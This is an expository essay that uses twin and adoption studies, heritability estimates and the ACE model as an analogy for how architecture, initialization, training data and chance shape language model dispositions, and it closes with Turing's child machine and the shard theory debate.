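# Behavioral genetics of human character as an analogy for AI dispositions

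## How twin studies divide up human differences, and how a language model is trained

Behavioral genetics is the study of how differences in behavior relate to differences in genes and surroundings. Researchers compare twins, adopted children and other relatives. According to Plomin's *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics* (2023), this work began in the 1920s, when newly invented intelligence tests gave researchers scores to compare. Much of the later work concerns character, specifically dispositions, which are stable tendencies to behave in a certain way across situations. Some people, for example, worry more or lie more readily than others.

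AI models have dispositions in this sense too. Some flatter their users more than others, or give way sooner when a user insists. The analogy applies the geneticists' question to these differences. How much of the variation among trained models is associated with the network's design and starting state, how much with the training data that people chose, and how much with chance? In humans, growing up in the same home seems to make adults only slightly more alike in character. If something similar held for models, choosing their training data carefully might shape their values less than developers hope. To judge whether it does, one needs to know what the human studies measure and how developers train models.

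### Twins, adoptees and the ACE model

Parents usually give their children both their genes and a home, so an anxious mother and her anxious son could be alike because of either. Studying twins helps separate the two influences. Identical twins (monozygotic, or MZ) come from one fertilized egg and start life with the same genes. Fraternal twins (dizygotic, or DZ) come from two eggs and, like ordinary siblings, share on average half of the genetic variants that differ from person to person. Both kinds of twins usually grow up in the same home at the same time, so if identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, their greater genetic similarity is the obvious explanation.

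Researchers measure a trait in many pairs of each kind and work out how closely the twins' scores go together. They express the result as a correlation, r, which is 0 if one twin's score gives no hint about the other's and 1 if the two scores match perfectly. The ACE model then splits the variance of the trait, meaning how widely people's scores spread around the average, into three shares that add up to 1:

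- A, the heritability, is the share that goes with genetic differences. The letter stands for "additive", because the model treats the effects of many genes as a simple sum.
- C, the shared or "common" environment, is the share that goes with whatever makes people raised together alike, apart from their genes.
- E, the nonshared environment, is everything else: unique experience, chance in development, and errors of measurement.

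Identical twins have all of A and all of C in common, so their correlation should equal A + C. Fraternal twins have all of C in common but only half of A, so theirs should equal ½A + C. Subtracting one from the other leaves half of A, and the rest follows. Chen, Moraczewski and Taylor (2025), in *Improving accuracy and precision of heritability estimation in twin studies*, give the three results under their usual name, Falconer's formula:

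A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

C = 2rDZ − rMZ

E = 1 − rMZ

Suppose that scores on a personality test correlate at 0.45 in identical twins and at 0.25 in fraternal twins. Then A = 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40, C = 2 × 0.25 − 0.45 = 0.05, and E = 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. Genetic differences are associated with 40% of the variance and the shared home with 5%, and E is the remaining 55%.

The estimate of C is especially fragile because any error in the fraternal correlation is doubled in C, and when C is small, the doubled error can be larger than C itself. A study of a thousand fraternal pairs could easily produce a correlation of 0.22 when the true figure is 0.25. The formulas would then give A = 0.46 and C = −0.01, an impossible share that an analyst would normally set to zero.

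Two unrelated children who grow up in the same adoptive home share an upbringing but no more genes than strangers do, so the correlation between them estimates C directly, without subtraction. Researchers can also compare adopted children with both sets of parents. As *Nurture might be nature* explains, resemblance to the biological parents reflects genes plus the environment before birth, while resemblance to the adoptive parents reflects the environment they provided. This works only if there was no selective placement, in which agencies place children with families who resemble their biological parents. *The estimation of environmental and genetic parental influences* states this condition and adds that adoption samples are hard to collect.

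Researchers with both twin and adoption data can check one method against the other. In *Beyond additive genetic effects*, a study of school performance across millions of pairs of Norwegian relatives, identical twins correlate at about 0.85, fraternal twins at about 0.50 and adoptive siblings at about 0.15. The twin formulas give C = 2 × 0.50 − 0.85 = 0.15, which matches the correlation for adoptive siblings. The match is encouraging but doesn't prove the simple model, and the study itself goes beyond additive effects to explain how similar the various relatives are.

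### What the formulas take for granted

Twin researchers must assume that identical twins do not have more similar environments than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. If this assumption is wrong, the formulas attribute the extra similarity to genes and overestimate heritability, as Barry, Walker and colleagues (2022) warn in *How to estimate heritability*. Moore and Shenk (2016), who attack the whole concept of heritability in *The heritability fallacy*, think this "equal environments assumption" is plainly false. Identical twins often share a placenta, which fraternal twins never do, and identical twins who shared one have more similar personalities than those who did not. People may also treat identical twins alike because they look alike.

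Part of this objection fails because, as Steven Byrnes points out in his essay *Heritability*, similar treatment violates the assumption only if it happens because parents know the twins are identical. If a child's genes lead him to test limits and his parents become stricter in response, any effect of that strictness on him counts toward heritability by definition. Some parents are also wrong about which kind of twins they have, and Byrnes quotes the behavior geneticist Eric Turkheimer as saying that studies of these families generally support the assumption as at least reasonable. The placenta is a harder problem to dismiss because it affects the twins before anyone can respond to their behavior.

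The formulas also assume that genetic effects add together, but some genes may matter only in combination with others. Identical twins share every such combination, while fraternal twins share fewer than half. This widens the gap between the two correlations, so the formulas overstate A and understate C. The opposite happens when people choose partners who resemble them, because fraternal twins then share more than half of the relevant variants and some genetic likeness ends up in C. A twin study's estimate of C near zero could therefore be too low or too high. This is a good reason to put weight on the correlation between adoptive siblings, which gene combinations do not distort.

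Finally, genes and homes must act independently of each other. Byrnes invents a case in which genes for conformity make children more likely to attend college in some homes and less likely in others. A twin study would count all of this variation as genetic, because identical twins raised in the same home would end up alike, even though the effect of the genes depends on the home. Based on the evidence he has found, he doubts that such interactions matter much in people. Whether they matter in networks is an open question, discussed below.

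### What a share of variance means

Each of the three shares describes differences within one population at one time. A heritability of 0.40 does not mean that 40% of a particular woman's anxiety came from her genes and the rest from her life, since all of her anxiety depended on both. Heritability also does not measure how much genes contribute to a trait in general. Genes build arms, but the number of arms a person has is barely heritable, as Byrnes notes, because most of the few people who differ from the rest have had accidents. Divorce is heritable, even though no gene contains instructions for it.

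Genes can also affect an outcome through the way other people treat those who carry them. In his book on the nature-nurture debate, which Byrnes discusses, Turkheimer borrows an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks, who imagined a society that despises red-haired children, feeds them badly and keeps them out of good schools. Genes for red hair would then be associated with low test scores, and a twin study would find the scores heritable, even though the effect would disappear if the mistreatment stopped.

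High heritability therefore does not make a trait hard to change. Moore and Shenk retell a thought experiment by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. A gardener grows varied seeds in two trays, one with a uniform, rich nutrient solution and the other with a uniform, poor one. Within each tray, all the variation in height comes from genetic differences, so heritability is 100% in both. But the plants in the poor solution are shorter on average, entirely because of the solution. Human height shows a similar pattern. Many studies put its heritability near 90%, yet South Koreans are on average almost five inches taller than North Koreans. A small C needs the same caution, because a cause that hardly varies among the cases studied will look unimportant however powerful it is, a problem known as range restriction.

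E, the non-shared environment, is the hardest share to interpret because it includes more than differences in the twins' experiences, such as having different teachers and friends. *Genetics of biologically based psychological differences* (Sallis, Davey Smith and Munafò, 2018) also lists mutations that arise in the body after conception, random biological processes and measurement error. In *Non-Shared Environment Doesn't Just Mean Schools And Peers*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2016) likens E to a dumpster and gives everyday examples of measurement error. If one twin guesses luckily on a multiple-choice test, or takes it while tired, the pair looks less alike than it is.

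This error can be large enough to change the estimates substantially. Suppose it accounts for a fifth of the variance in the invented personality scores above. Then 0.20 of the 0.55 in E comes from the test, and only 0.35 reflects lasting differences between the twins. With the error removed, the correlations rise to about 0.56 and 0.31, A rises from 0.40 to 0.50, C barely changes, and E falls to 0.44. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that error should not be counted as part of the nonshared environment, and that researchers should estimate it separately by measuring the same person repeatedly. Repeated measurement is laborious with people but easy with AI models.

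### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It takes in a passage as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. Its architecture is its fixed design, meaning how many layers it has and how they connect. Within that design, its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers it multiplies and adds to turn input into output. The weights start out random, so the predictions are useless until the network is trained.

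*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) documents a small model from the company Gensyn in unusual detail. The model has 24 layers and 1.61 billion weights. A program drew the starting weights from a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.02 and the tails cut off. At each step of pretraining, the network predicted the next token throughout a batch of text, and the program measured the error and shifted every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Pretraining took 80,957 steps and about four weeks of computing, and covered 400 billion tokens. The corpus was about 80% web pages, 12% computer code, and 8% science and mathematics.

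A network at this stage is called a base model. It continues text and has not yet been trained as an assistant. That happens in post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a full account of it. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The team followed it with "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then with a shorter stage on long documents. To turn the base model into one that reasons step by step, they trained it on examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and a reward strengthens the successful ones. For the larger of the two model sizes, the stages up to the base model took about 47 days and post-training took about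 nine.

They also post-trained the same base models in other ways, such as to give short, direct answers or with rewards alone. These variants share a base model but differ in their later training. This has no exact human counterpart, though it resembles the case of twins adopted by different families late in childhood. The boundary between the training stages is less sharp than their names suggest. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in midtraining to prepare the models for later training. When people speak of the data a developer chose, they may mean data from any stage, from filtered web pages to the last few thousand example answers.

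### Where chance enters

Chance affects the starting weights and the order of the data. Both normally depend on a random seed, a number from which a program generates all its supposedly random choices. OPEN-1B's seed, 42, determined every initial weight, which source would supply the next document, and the order of documents within each source. A rerun with seed 43 would have the same architecture and recipe but would start from different weights and process the data in a different order. It would also train on slightly different text, because training covered only 89% of the corpus and the seed determined which documents were left out.

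The remaining source is arithmetic. Computers round, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010. Real chips keep many more digits, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) shows the same effect with numbers as simple as 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. The graphics processors (GPUs) that train networks split each sum across thousands of parallel calculations and may combine the parts in a different order on different hardware, or from one run to the next. Anyone who follows a published recipe exactly will therefore tend to get slightly different weights.

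The discrepancies start out tiny, but training magnifies them. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) measured a discrepancy of 0.003% in the output of a single operation. They also found that changing one bit in the initial weights leads to vastly different final models, a result that *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites. Engineers can now remove this kind of chance if they accept slower training or extra work. Gensyn did so for OPEN-1B, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek describes training software in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that always adds numbers in the same order. The same seed and recipe then yield the same model to the last bit, whereas researchers have no way to remove chance from the development of twins.

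It is harder to say how much each source contributes, partly because their effects overlap. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small language models, five for each condition, and measured the standard deviation of their final prediction error. It was 0.0076 when only the initialization varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, the last figure would be about 0.0105. Five models per condition are too few to estimate these figures precisely, but either source alone seems to produce most of the spread that the two produce together.

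Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained small networks on statements about the geometry of cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each network, that is, trained it further, on a small set of examples of a new kind of question. Some networks could apply the new skill to unfamiliar combinations of cities, but most could not. The researchers then took ten runs and crossed their initializations (starting weights) with their data orders. Initializations and data orders from successful runs did no better than others when they were paired differently, so success depended on the specific combination. The ACE model leaves out this kind of interaction. However, the networks were tiny, and the study measured a skill rather than a disposition. Similar experiments on large models are rare because, as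 *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes, training a large language model repeatedly with new seeds costs too much.

The chance events described so far happen during training and permanently affect the weights. Chance also affects each answer a finished model gives. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get a cautious answer one time and a bold one the next. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, so one would expect the same answer every time.

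In practice the output can still vary. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which numbers are added. This changes the rounding, which occasionally changes which of two tokens the model picks. Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the variation to this cause in September 2025. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the company then removed the variation and got identical output in 1,000 repeated runs, but the model ran considerably slower.

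A model can answer the same question differently each time, much as a person may score differently on a test when tired. A researcher who asks two models a question once each and gets different answers has therefore learned little about their dispositions. But a model can answer each time with no memory of having heard the question before, so the researcher can ask it a thousand times and average the answers. The repeated measurement that Chen and colleagues want for people takes very little effort with models, and a careful study can use it to keep this noise out of E.

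### The correspondence to be tested

Put side by side, the two sets of concepts suggest the following match.

| Share | Among people | Among models |
|---|---|---|
| A | Genes | Architecture and initialization |
| C | The upbringing that siblings share | Training data that developers chose |
| E | Unique experience, chance in development, measurement error | Chance in training, plus variation between answers where nobody has averaged it out |

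Initialization is the hardest part to place in this comparison. It resembles genes because it is there before any training, but it also resembles chance because nobody chose it and a new seed replaces it. Most reruns change both the initialization and the data order, so under this matching they vary part of A as well as E. Other writers match the parts differently, and some treat pretraining as the counterpart of genes.

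Researchers can at least turn the match into experiments. Two training runs with the same architecture, starting weights and corpus, but a different data order, correspond to identical twins raised in one home. Different architectures trained on the same corpus correspond to adoptive siblings. An experimenter can set up either case deliberately and interpret the result without assumptions about equal environments or selective placement. But there is no natural population of models. Shares of variance depend on how much each cause varies, and among models that is largely up to whoever assembles the sample.

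## What twin and adoption studies found about character

In 2000 Turkheimer condensed several decades of research into a short article, *Three Laws of Behavior Genetics and What They Mean*. He acknowledged that critics might name many exceptions. In slightly different words, the laws are:

1. All human behavioral traits are heritable.
2. Growing up in the same family has a smaller effect than genes do.
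3. Genes and families together leave much of the variation in complex traits unexplained.

Turkheimer's first law concerns the effect of genes (A), the second the effect of growing up in the same family (C), and the third the variation that neither explains (E). He rejects the conclusion that genes matter and families don't, partly because researchers can measure genetic similarity much better than similarity of experience. Identical and fraternal twins differ in genetic likeness by a known amount, but nobody knows how alike two siblings' experiences were. If some pairs of people had lived through exactly the same events, and other pairs had shared a random half of them, researchers could measure the total effect of the environment as precisely as they now measure the effect of genes. No such people exist, but a developer can give two AI models exactly the same data.

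### The average over all traits

In *Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (2015), Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues gathered virtually every twin study published between 1958 and 2012. The 2,748 publications covered 17,804 traits, from blood pressure and height to depression, and the average heritability was 0.49.

In this work, the published estimates of C, the contribution of the shared environment, averaged 0.17. People often cite the work as showing that this contribution is almost zero, but that figure comes from a separate calculation. Identical twins correlated at 0.64 on average and fraternal twins at 0.34, and applying Falconer's formula to these averages gives C = 2 × 0.34 − 0.64 = 0.04.

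The two figures differ because of how researchers choose their models. Researchers cannot estimate both C and the effects of gene combinations from twin correlations alone, so they usually choose one based on the correlations. If the fraternal correlation is more than half the identical one, they include C. If it is less than half, they include gene combinations and count C as zero. Suppose the formula gives C = 0.20 in one study and −0.12 in another. The average is 0.04, but the second study's C is reported as 0, so the average of the published figures is 0.10. As an average, 0.17 is therefore too high. But 0.04 may be too low, because gene combinations in some traits can cancel out real effects of upbringing in others.

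We can learn little about character from either number, because both also cover traits such as the shape of the eyeball. The table below applies Falconer's formulas to the average twin correlations that Polderman and colleagues give for traits closer to character.

| Trait | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | A | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperament and personality | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.48 | −0.01 | 0.53 |
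| Depressive episodes | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Conduct disorders | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Alcohol disorders | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Social values | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

C is zero for personality, modest for bad conduct and drinking, and larger than A for values. The values estimate, in the last row, is the least certain because it rests on only 45 fraternal correlations, and its C has a standard error of about 0.13. But the published estimates of C for social values average 0.27, so the high figure is probably not due to chance.

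### Personality

Psychologists most often describe personality by the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency to worry and be upset) and openness to experience. They usually measure these traits with questionnaires that people fill in about themselves. *Heritability of personality* (Vukasović and Bratko, 2015) combined studies of the Big Five and similar schemes, with more than 100,000 participants. The average heritability was 0.40, and it did not depend on the scheme or on whether the participants were men or women. Twin studies gave a higher estimate (0.47) than family and adoption studies (0.22).

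This is a large gap for two methods that should give similar estimates. *Heritability of Personality* (Bratko, Butković and Vukasović Hlupić, 2017) compared the different kinds of relatives in the same studies. In one large Virginia sample, the correlation was 0.14 between mothers and their children and 0.11 between fathers and their children. Parents and children share half of their genetic variants, so a heritability of 0.47 would predict a correlation of about 0.24 if genetic effects added up.

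Gene combinations could explain the shortfall. A child inherits single variants from each parent but not the parent's combinations, so any effect that depends on a combination makes identical twins alike without making children like their parents. In the simplest case, fraternal twins share a quarter of such effects. If single variants account for 0.22 of the variance, as the family and adoption studies suggest, the twin correlations for personality in the table then imply 0.17 for combinations and 0.08 for C. Bratko and colleagues consider combinations a possible reason for the gap but don't rule out some other feature of twin or adoption studies. Age is one candidate, since parents are a generation older than their children when they answer the questionnaires, and different genes may matter at 15 and at 45.

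The gap leaves the size of A uncertain, but it is little reason to think C is large. Parents and children who live together share both genes and a home, yet their personalities correlate at less than 0.15. Adoptive relatives share only the home, and the National Research Council's *Juvenile Antisocial Behavior* (1994) reports that they bear little resemblance to one another.

Another test uses identical twins who grew up in different homes. Bratko and colleagues list three such studies, with correlations of 0.52, 0.56 and 0.28. The average is 0.45, almost the same as for identical twins who grew up together. This result is weaker than its fame suggests, because the three studies had 177 pairs between them and the largest had the lowest correlation.

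### Antisocial and prosocial behavior

Personality questionnaires provide little information about whether a person treats others well, which is the part of character most relevant to the comparison with AI. In 2002, Rhee and Waldman combined 51 twin and adoption studies of antisocial behavior, covering aggression, delinquency and crime. The separate effects of genetic variants, added together, accounted for 32% of the variance, combinations of variants for 9%, the shared environment for 16% and the nonshared environment for 43%. These shares were much the same for males and females but varied with age and with how researchers defined and measured the behavior.

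So upbringing does affect antisocial behavior, though not by much. Rhee and Waldman also found weaker family influence in studies comparing adoptees with their parents than in studies comparing adoptive siblings or twins. Siblings live in the same neighborhood, often attend the same school, and spend time together, and some of this may encourage bad behavior whatever the parents are like.

The same contrast is sharper for years of schooling. Plomin and Kawakami, in *Nature, nurture and nonshared environment in cognitive development*, cite a correlation of 0.37 between adoptive siblings but an average of 0.08 between adoptive parents and the children they raised. The parents' own traits may therefore account for only a small part of the shared-environment effect (C).

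The best evidence on kindness comes from studies of children. Knafo and Plomin (2006), in *Prosocial behavior from early to middle childhood*, followed 9,424 pairs of twins, whose parents rated how helpful and considerate the children were at ages 2, 3, 4 and 7. At age 2, the shared environment accounted for 47% of the variance on average and genes for 32%. By age 7, the shared environment's share had fallen to 3% and that of genes had risen to 61%.

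Parents' ratings can inflate C because the same parent usually rates both twins, and a generous parent will rate both as kind. The decline in C may therefore reflect parents getting better at telling their children apart. But teachers also rated the twins at age 7, and their ratings largely agreed that C was small. *The Developmental Origins of a Disposition Toward Empathy*, a smaller study, covered the earlier years without depending on parents' ratings. Researchers watched 409 pairs of young twins as a mother or an examiner pretended to be in pain, and noted whether each child showed concern or tried to help. Between 14 and 36 months, the genetic effects grew and the shared environmental effects shrank. The decline in C seems to be real, though the exact size of C at age 2 is less certain.

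Intelligence follows a similar course over a longer period. In one study that Plomin and Kawakami describe, adoptive siblings' scores correlated at 0.33 at an average age of 8 and at 0.02 when the same children took tests again ten years later.

*On the genetic and environmental sources of social and political participation* gives the usual explanation for why the influence of a home fades. Young people who leave home gain more freedom and seek out surroundings that suit their inherited tendencies, so genes account for more of the differences between them and the childhood home accounts for less. This may well partly explain the pattern in adults, but seven-year-olds still live at home. If the explanation also holds for kindness, even the small freedoms of early childhood, such as choosing whom to play with, must be enough to start the process.

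Knafo and Plomin also found that the nonshared environment contributed mainly to change. An experience that made one twin kinder than the other at 3 tended not to keep her kinder at 7. Some of E in a single survey may therefore reflect passing states, which would not count as dispositions.

### Religion and politics

Upbringing most clearly affects people's beliefs and affiliations. Polderman and colleagues single out religion and spirituality as a trait for which twin correlations suggest a substantial shared environment. Children raised by Catholics mostly become Catholics, and they learn Catholic doctrine rather than inheriting it genetically.

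Political attitudes are a good test of whether parents' influence lasts. If children only go along with their parents while living with them, the resemblance should disappear in adulthood. Willoughby and colleagues (2021), in *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. For most of the seven attitudes they measured, both parents had influenced their children through genes and by other means. The influence of the parental environment was largest for political orientation and egalitarianism (support for equality). Genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism.

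The result for religiousness seems inconsistent with the twin studies, but the influence of the home may have faded with age here too. Devoutness could depend more on temperament at 35 than at 15, when parents decided who went to church. The samples and methods differ too much to be sure. For political orientation, though, the home still had an influence more than a decade after most people leave it.

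Sweden provides evidence on conduct as well as opinion. *It Runs in the Family* uses records of who stood for national, county or municipal office to compare adoptees with their biological and adoptive parents. Just 2.27% of people became candidates, but having a politically active parent raised the chance by 5 percentage points. Influences before and after birth were equally strong. But running for office takes contacts and know-how as well as conviction, and an adoptive parent in politics can provide all three.

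Across these studies, sharing a home makes children more alike in what they are loyal to than in how anxious, sociable or kind they are. A plausible explanation is that parents can teach a child which party to support, but can rarely make a shy child outgoing by telling them to be. None of the studies tests this explanation directly.

### The search for what makes twins differ

Identical twins from the same home correlate at about 0.47 in personality, so their personalities differ considerably. Plomin and Kawakami trace the puzzle of these differences to 1976, when Loehlin and Nichols proposed that environmental effects seemed to "operate almost randomly". In 1987 Plomin and Daniels put the question in the title of a review, *Why are children in the same family so different from one another?* They hoped the answer would be experiences that siblings did not share. One child might have stricter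 parents, a better teacher or rougher friends. If they were right, researchers could measure these differences and see which mattered.

Researchers had little success identifying the experiences that make siblings differ. Turkheimer and his colleague Mary Waldron reviewed 43 studies that compared measured differences in siblings' environments with differences in how the siblings turned out. The nonshared environment accounted for at least half of the variance, but the measured experiences that siblings did not share accounted for a median of less than 2%.

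Turkheimer thinks that the idea behind the search confused two meanings of "nonshared". An event is objectively nonshared if it happens to only one sibling. It is effectively nonshared if it makes siblings different, even if it happens to both. For example, after their parents divorce, one child may become withdrawn and her brother more self-reliant. A twin study would count this effect as E, even though both children lived through the divorce. A small C therefore means that family events do not make siblings more alike, but the events may still affect each of them. On this view, E is mostly the unsystematic result of all kinds of events, shared or not. Plomin and Daniels had considered a similar possibility and called it a "gloomy prospect" because accidents and chance encounters give researchers so little to study. Turkheimer concludes that the gloomy prospect is true.

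Judith Rich Harris, an independent scholar, proposed in her book *The Nurture Assumption* that the experiences that shape personality happen outside the home, chiefly among other children. This would explain why parents seem to have so little effect. It explains less well why identical twins differ, since they usually attend the same school and often share friends, and shared influences should make them more alike. Harris concedes in a later essay, *Why do people — even identical twins — differ from one another in personality?*, that there is too little evidence to confirm or reject her idea.

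She thinks the data allow only one other explanation, which is randomness. She doubts that small accidents of experience could have much effect when large, systematic differences in upbringing have so little, and thinks biological chance is more likely. The genome is far too small to specify every connection in the brain, so, she argues, identical twins have different brains for the same reason they have different freckles. She thinks biological chance almost certainly explains some of the variation in personality but is very unlikely to explain all of it.

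Plomin (2024), in *Nonshared environment: Real but random*, has come to a similar view. He writes that researchers have searched for thirty years without finding systematic causes, even among leading candidates such as parenting. He suggests that the causes may be noise in biological systems, such as mutations in the body's cells, or the peculiar ways in which people perceive their experiences, rather than events themselves.

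No experience that researchers have measured has a large effect that is consistent from one child to the next. The differences described as random could come from noise in the developing brain or from thousands of small experiences that affect each child differently. Researchers can hardly tell these explanations apart in people, because they cannot raise the same child twice.

### Are the twin estimates too high?

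Researchers can now estimate heritability directly from DNA, and the results are often much lower than those from twin studies. Scott Alexander's essay *Missing Heritability* reviews the dispute. Most of the evidence concerns years of schooling, because surveys routinely record it. Twin studies put the heritability of schooling at about 40%. Researchers have searched the DNA of up to three million people for variants associated with more schooling and combined these into a "polygenic score" that predicts how much schooling a person gets. One score described in the essay accounted for 14% of the variance, but only about 4 percentage points reflected direct effects of a person's own genes. The rest came from things correlated with genes, such as ancestry or the homes that parents with those genes provide.

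A low score doesn't by itself refute the twin studies. *The Fourth Law of Behavior Genetics* proposes that a typical trait depends on very many variants with tiny effects, so a search may have missed most of them. Newer methods avoid this problem by estimating the total effect of genes without identifying any. By chance, some pairs of ordinary siblings share 40% of their varying genes and others 60%. If pairs who share more are also more alike, genes are the likely reason, because all the pairs grew up as siblings. For schooling, this method gave a heritability of 40% in Iceland, with a margin of 15 points either way, but 14% in Britain. A later analysis of six datasets gave 8% for schooling and 75% for performance on cognitive tests.

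The geneticist Sasha Gusev, whom Alexander quotes, concludes that twin studies either overstate heritability by a factor of two or three or measure something different. Alexander thinks the twin studies are mostly right. He cites studies of parents who are wrong about whether their twins are identical, along with studies of adoptees and large family trees that support the high figures. He suspects that DNA methods miss rare variants and gene combinations. But he admits that neither camp has explained why DNA methods show the same shortfall in heritability for creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, as for schooling. It is hard to see how parents' treatment of twins or people's choice of spouse could affect the kidneys.

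Alexander's defense is weaker for character than for intelligence. In personality research, adoption and family studies give heritability estimates about half as large as those from twin studies, which is roughly what Gusev would expect.

Suppose Gusev is right, and identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins partly because their surroundings are more alike. If this extra likeness is s, the correlation for identical twins is A + C + s, while that for fraternal twins is still ½A + C. With the personality correlations from the table, 0.47 and 0.23, halving A to 0.24 gives s = 0.12 and C = 0.11. Cutting A to a third, 0.16, gives C = 0.15, almost as large as A. Twin studies alone therefore cannot establish that families matter less than genes. The better evidence for a small C in personality is the weak resemblance between adoptive relatives, which does not depend on comparing two kinds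 of twins.

Heritability itself would survive in a weaker form. Turkheimer explains elsewhere that the first law rests on the observation that more closely related people tend to be more alike on any trait. The dispute is over how much of this likeness genes cause.

The estimate of E hardly depends on the dispute, because it uses only identical twins who grew up together. Differences between these twins account for 0.53 of the variance on personality tests. Even if measurement error made up a fifth of all the variance, real differences between people with the same genes and the same parents would account for about 0.41 of the remainder.

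## Proposals for what in an AI corresponds to genes and to upbringing

Treating architecture and initialization as a model's genes is only one version of the analogy. Researchers have divided nature from nurture in different places, and their choice largely determines which of the two turns out to matter more. The oldest proposal dates from 1950.

### Turing's child machine

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty programmers, working steadily for fifty years and wasting nothing, could write by hand a program that would pass for a person in a typed conversation. He thought it would be quicker to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it. He saw an adult mind as having three components: its initial state, say at birth, its education, and its experience other than education.

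Turing then compared the search for a good child machine to evolution. He matched the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. The experimenter teaches one machine, sees how well it learns, and tries another. Turing hoped this would be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to correct it.

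His three components look like A, C and E, but they divide things differently. If two sisters differ because they had different teachers, that difference belongs to E, even though it comes from education. The street where they both play can contribute to C without anyone having planned it. Similarly, a web page that no developer ever read is hardly education, but two networks trained on the same corpus both learn from it if the corpus includes it.

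Turing left open how much the child machine should inherit. He compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", but he also considered building in a complete system of logical inference. Unlike in children, the size of the inherited part in machines is a design decision.

Turing placed rewards and punishments on the side of education. A machine could be built so that a reward made the events just before it more likely to recur and a punishment made them less likely. He saw that teaching this way would be slow, because each signal carries little information. A yes or a no can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so twenty of them can single out one possibility among about a million, and teaching a child a poem would take far more than twenty. Turing therefore wanted other, "unemotional" channels for conveying information to the pupil.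 Pretraining fits this description fairly well, since the network gets a correction for every token of text, and developers usually add rewards only later.

Turing also recommended including a random element. He saw learning as a search for behavior that satisfies the teacher, and he thought a random search would work better than a systematic one because a great many behaviors would probably qualify. He did not spell this out, but two machines with the same structure and education could then both satisfy their teacher and still behave differently in situations the teacher never tested, a difference that would count as E in a twin study.

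### Shard theory and its critic

In 2022 the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, an account of how people come to value things. Daniel Filan, introducing Pope on the podcast AXRP (2023), said the theory focuses on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. Pope and Turner assume that genes lay out the large regions of the brain but leave the fine wiring of the cortex mostly random initially. They also assume that the brain learns by constantly predicting what will happen next, and from rewards produced by fairly simple circuits that genes specify.

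Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who likes juice. Suppose her genes build a circuit that produces a reward whenever she is hungry and tastes sugar. She happens to grab a juice pouch in front of her and drinks, and the reward makes her more likely to grab the next one. Later, when she has learned that things behind her still exist, she turns around, sees a pouch and drinks. The reward strengthens turning around as well. After many such episodes she has a set of habits and plans that lead her to juice, and they are strongest in situations like those where juice rewarded her before. Pope and Turner call such a set a shard.

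She comes to want juice rather than the reward. Nothing in her history has strengthened a plan to stimulate the sugar circuit with a wire, so as an adult she may reject the idea even if she knows it would work. Pope and Turner explain kindness in the same way. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few send the same amount of money to save a distant one. Pope and Turner's explanation is that people were mostly rewarded for helping children face to face, so the habit of helping is strongest there. The explanation is neat, but they fitted it to behavior that was already well known.

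Pope and Turner also argue that genes could not do much more than this. People learn the idea of death, and it presumably involves different neurons in different people, so genes cannot make us afraid of death by wiring particular neurons to a fear circuit.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected that this was close to a "blank slate" theory, in which minds start nearly empty and experience fills them. He pointed out that political, religious and moral values are moderately heritable. Heritability also tends to rise with age, as in the studies of intelligence and of kindness in young children. Miller argued that it should fall if genes only set up a reward system before birth and learning did the rest. He also cited brain-imaging studies that found genetic influences on wiring throughout the cortex. Finally, he thought the argument about death would wrongly imply that genes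 cannot build a heart or a spine, since they have no access to the finished organ or bone structure either.

Miller also wrote that the shared environment has little effect on many values, which overstates the case. The adoption study of political attitudes found that parents' influence on political orientation lasts well into adulthood. Miller counted local culture as part of the shared environment, but most twin studies draw all their families from one culture and so can't measure its effect.

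Pope replied that he guessed genes explain about half the variance in a typical trait, including values. He and Turner were making a claim about how genes influence values, and he thought it ruled out only extreme genetic determinism. Turner gave the example of mathematical ability, which seems to be heritable. Our ancestors had little use for mathematics, so evolution is unlikely to have built a circuit for it. Genes might instead affect how well certain brain regions learn, and people might end up using those regions for mathematics.

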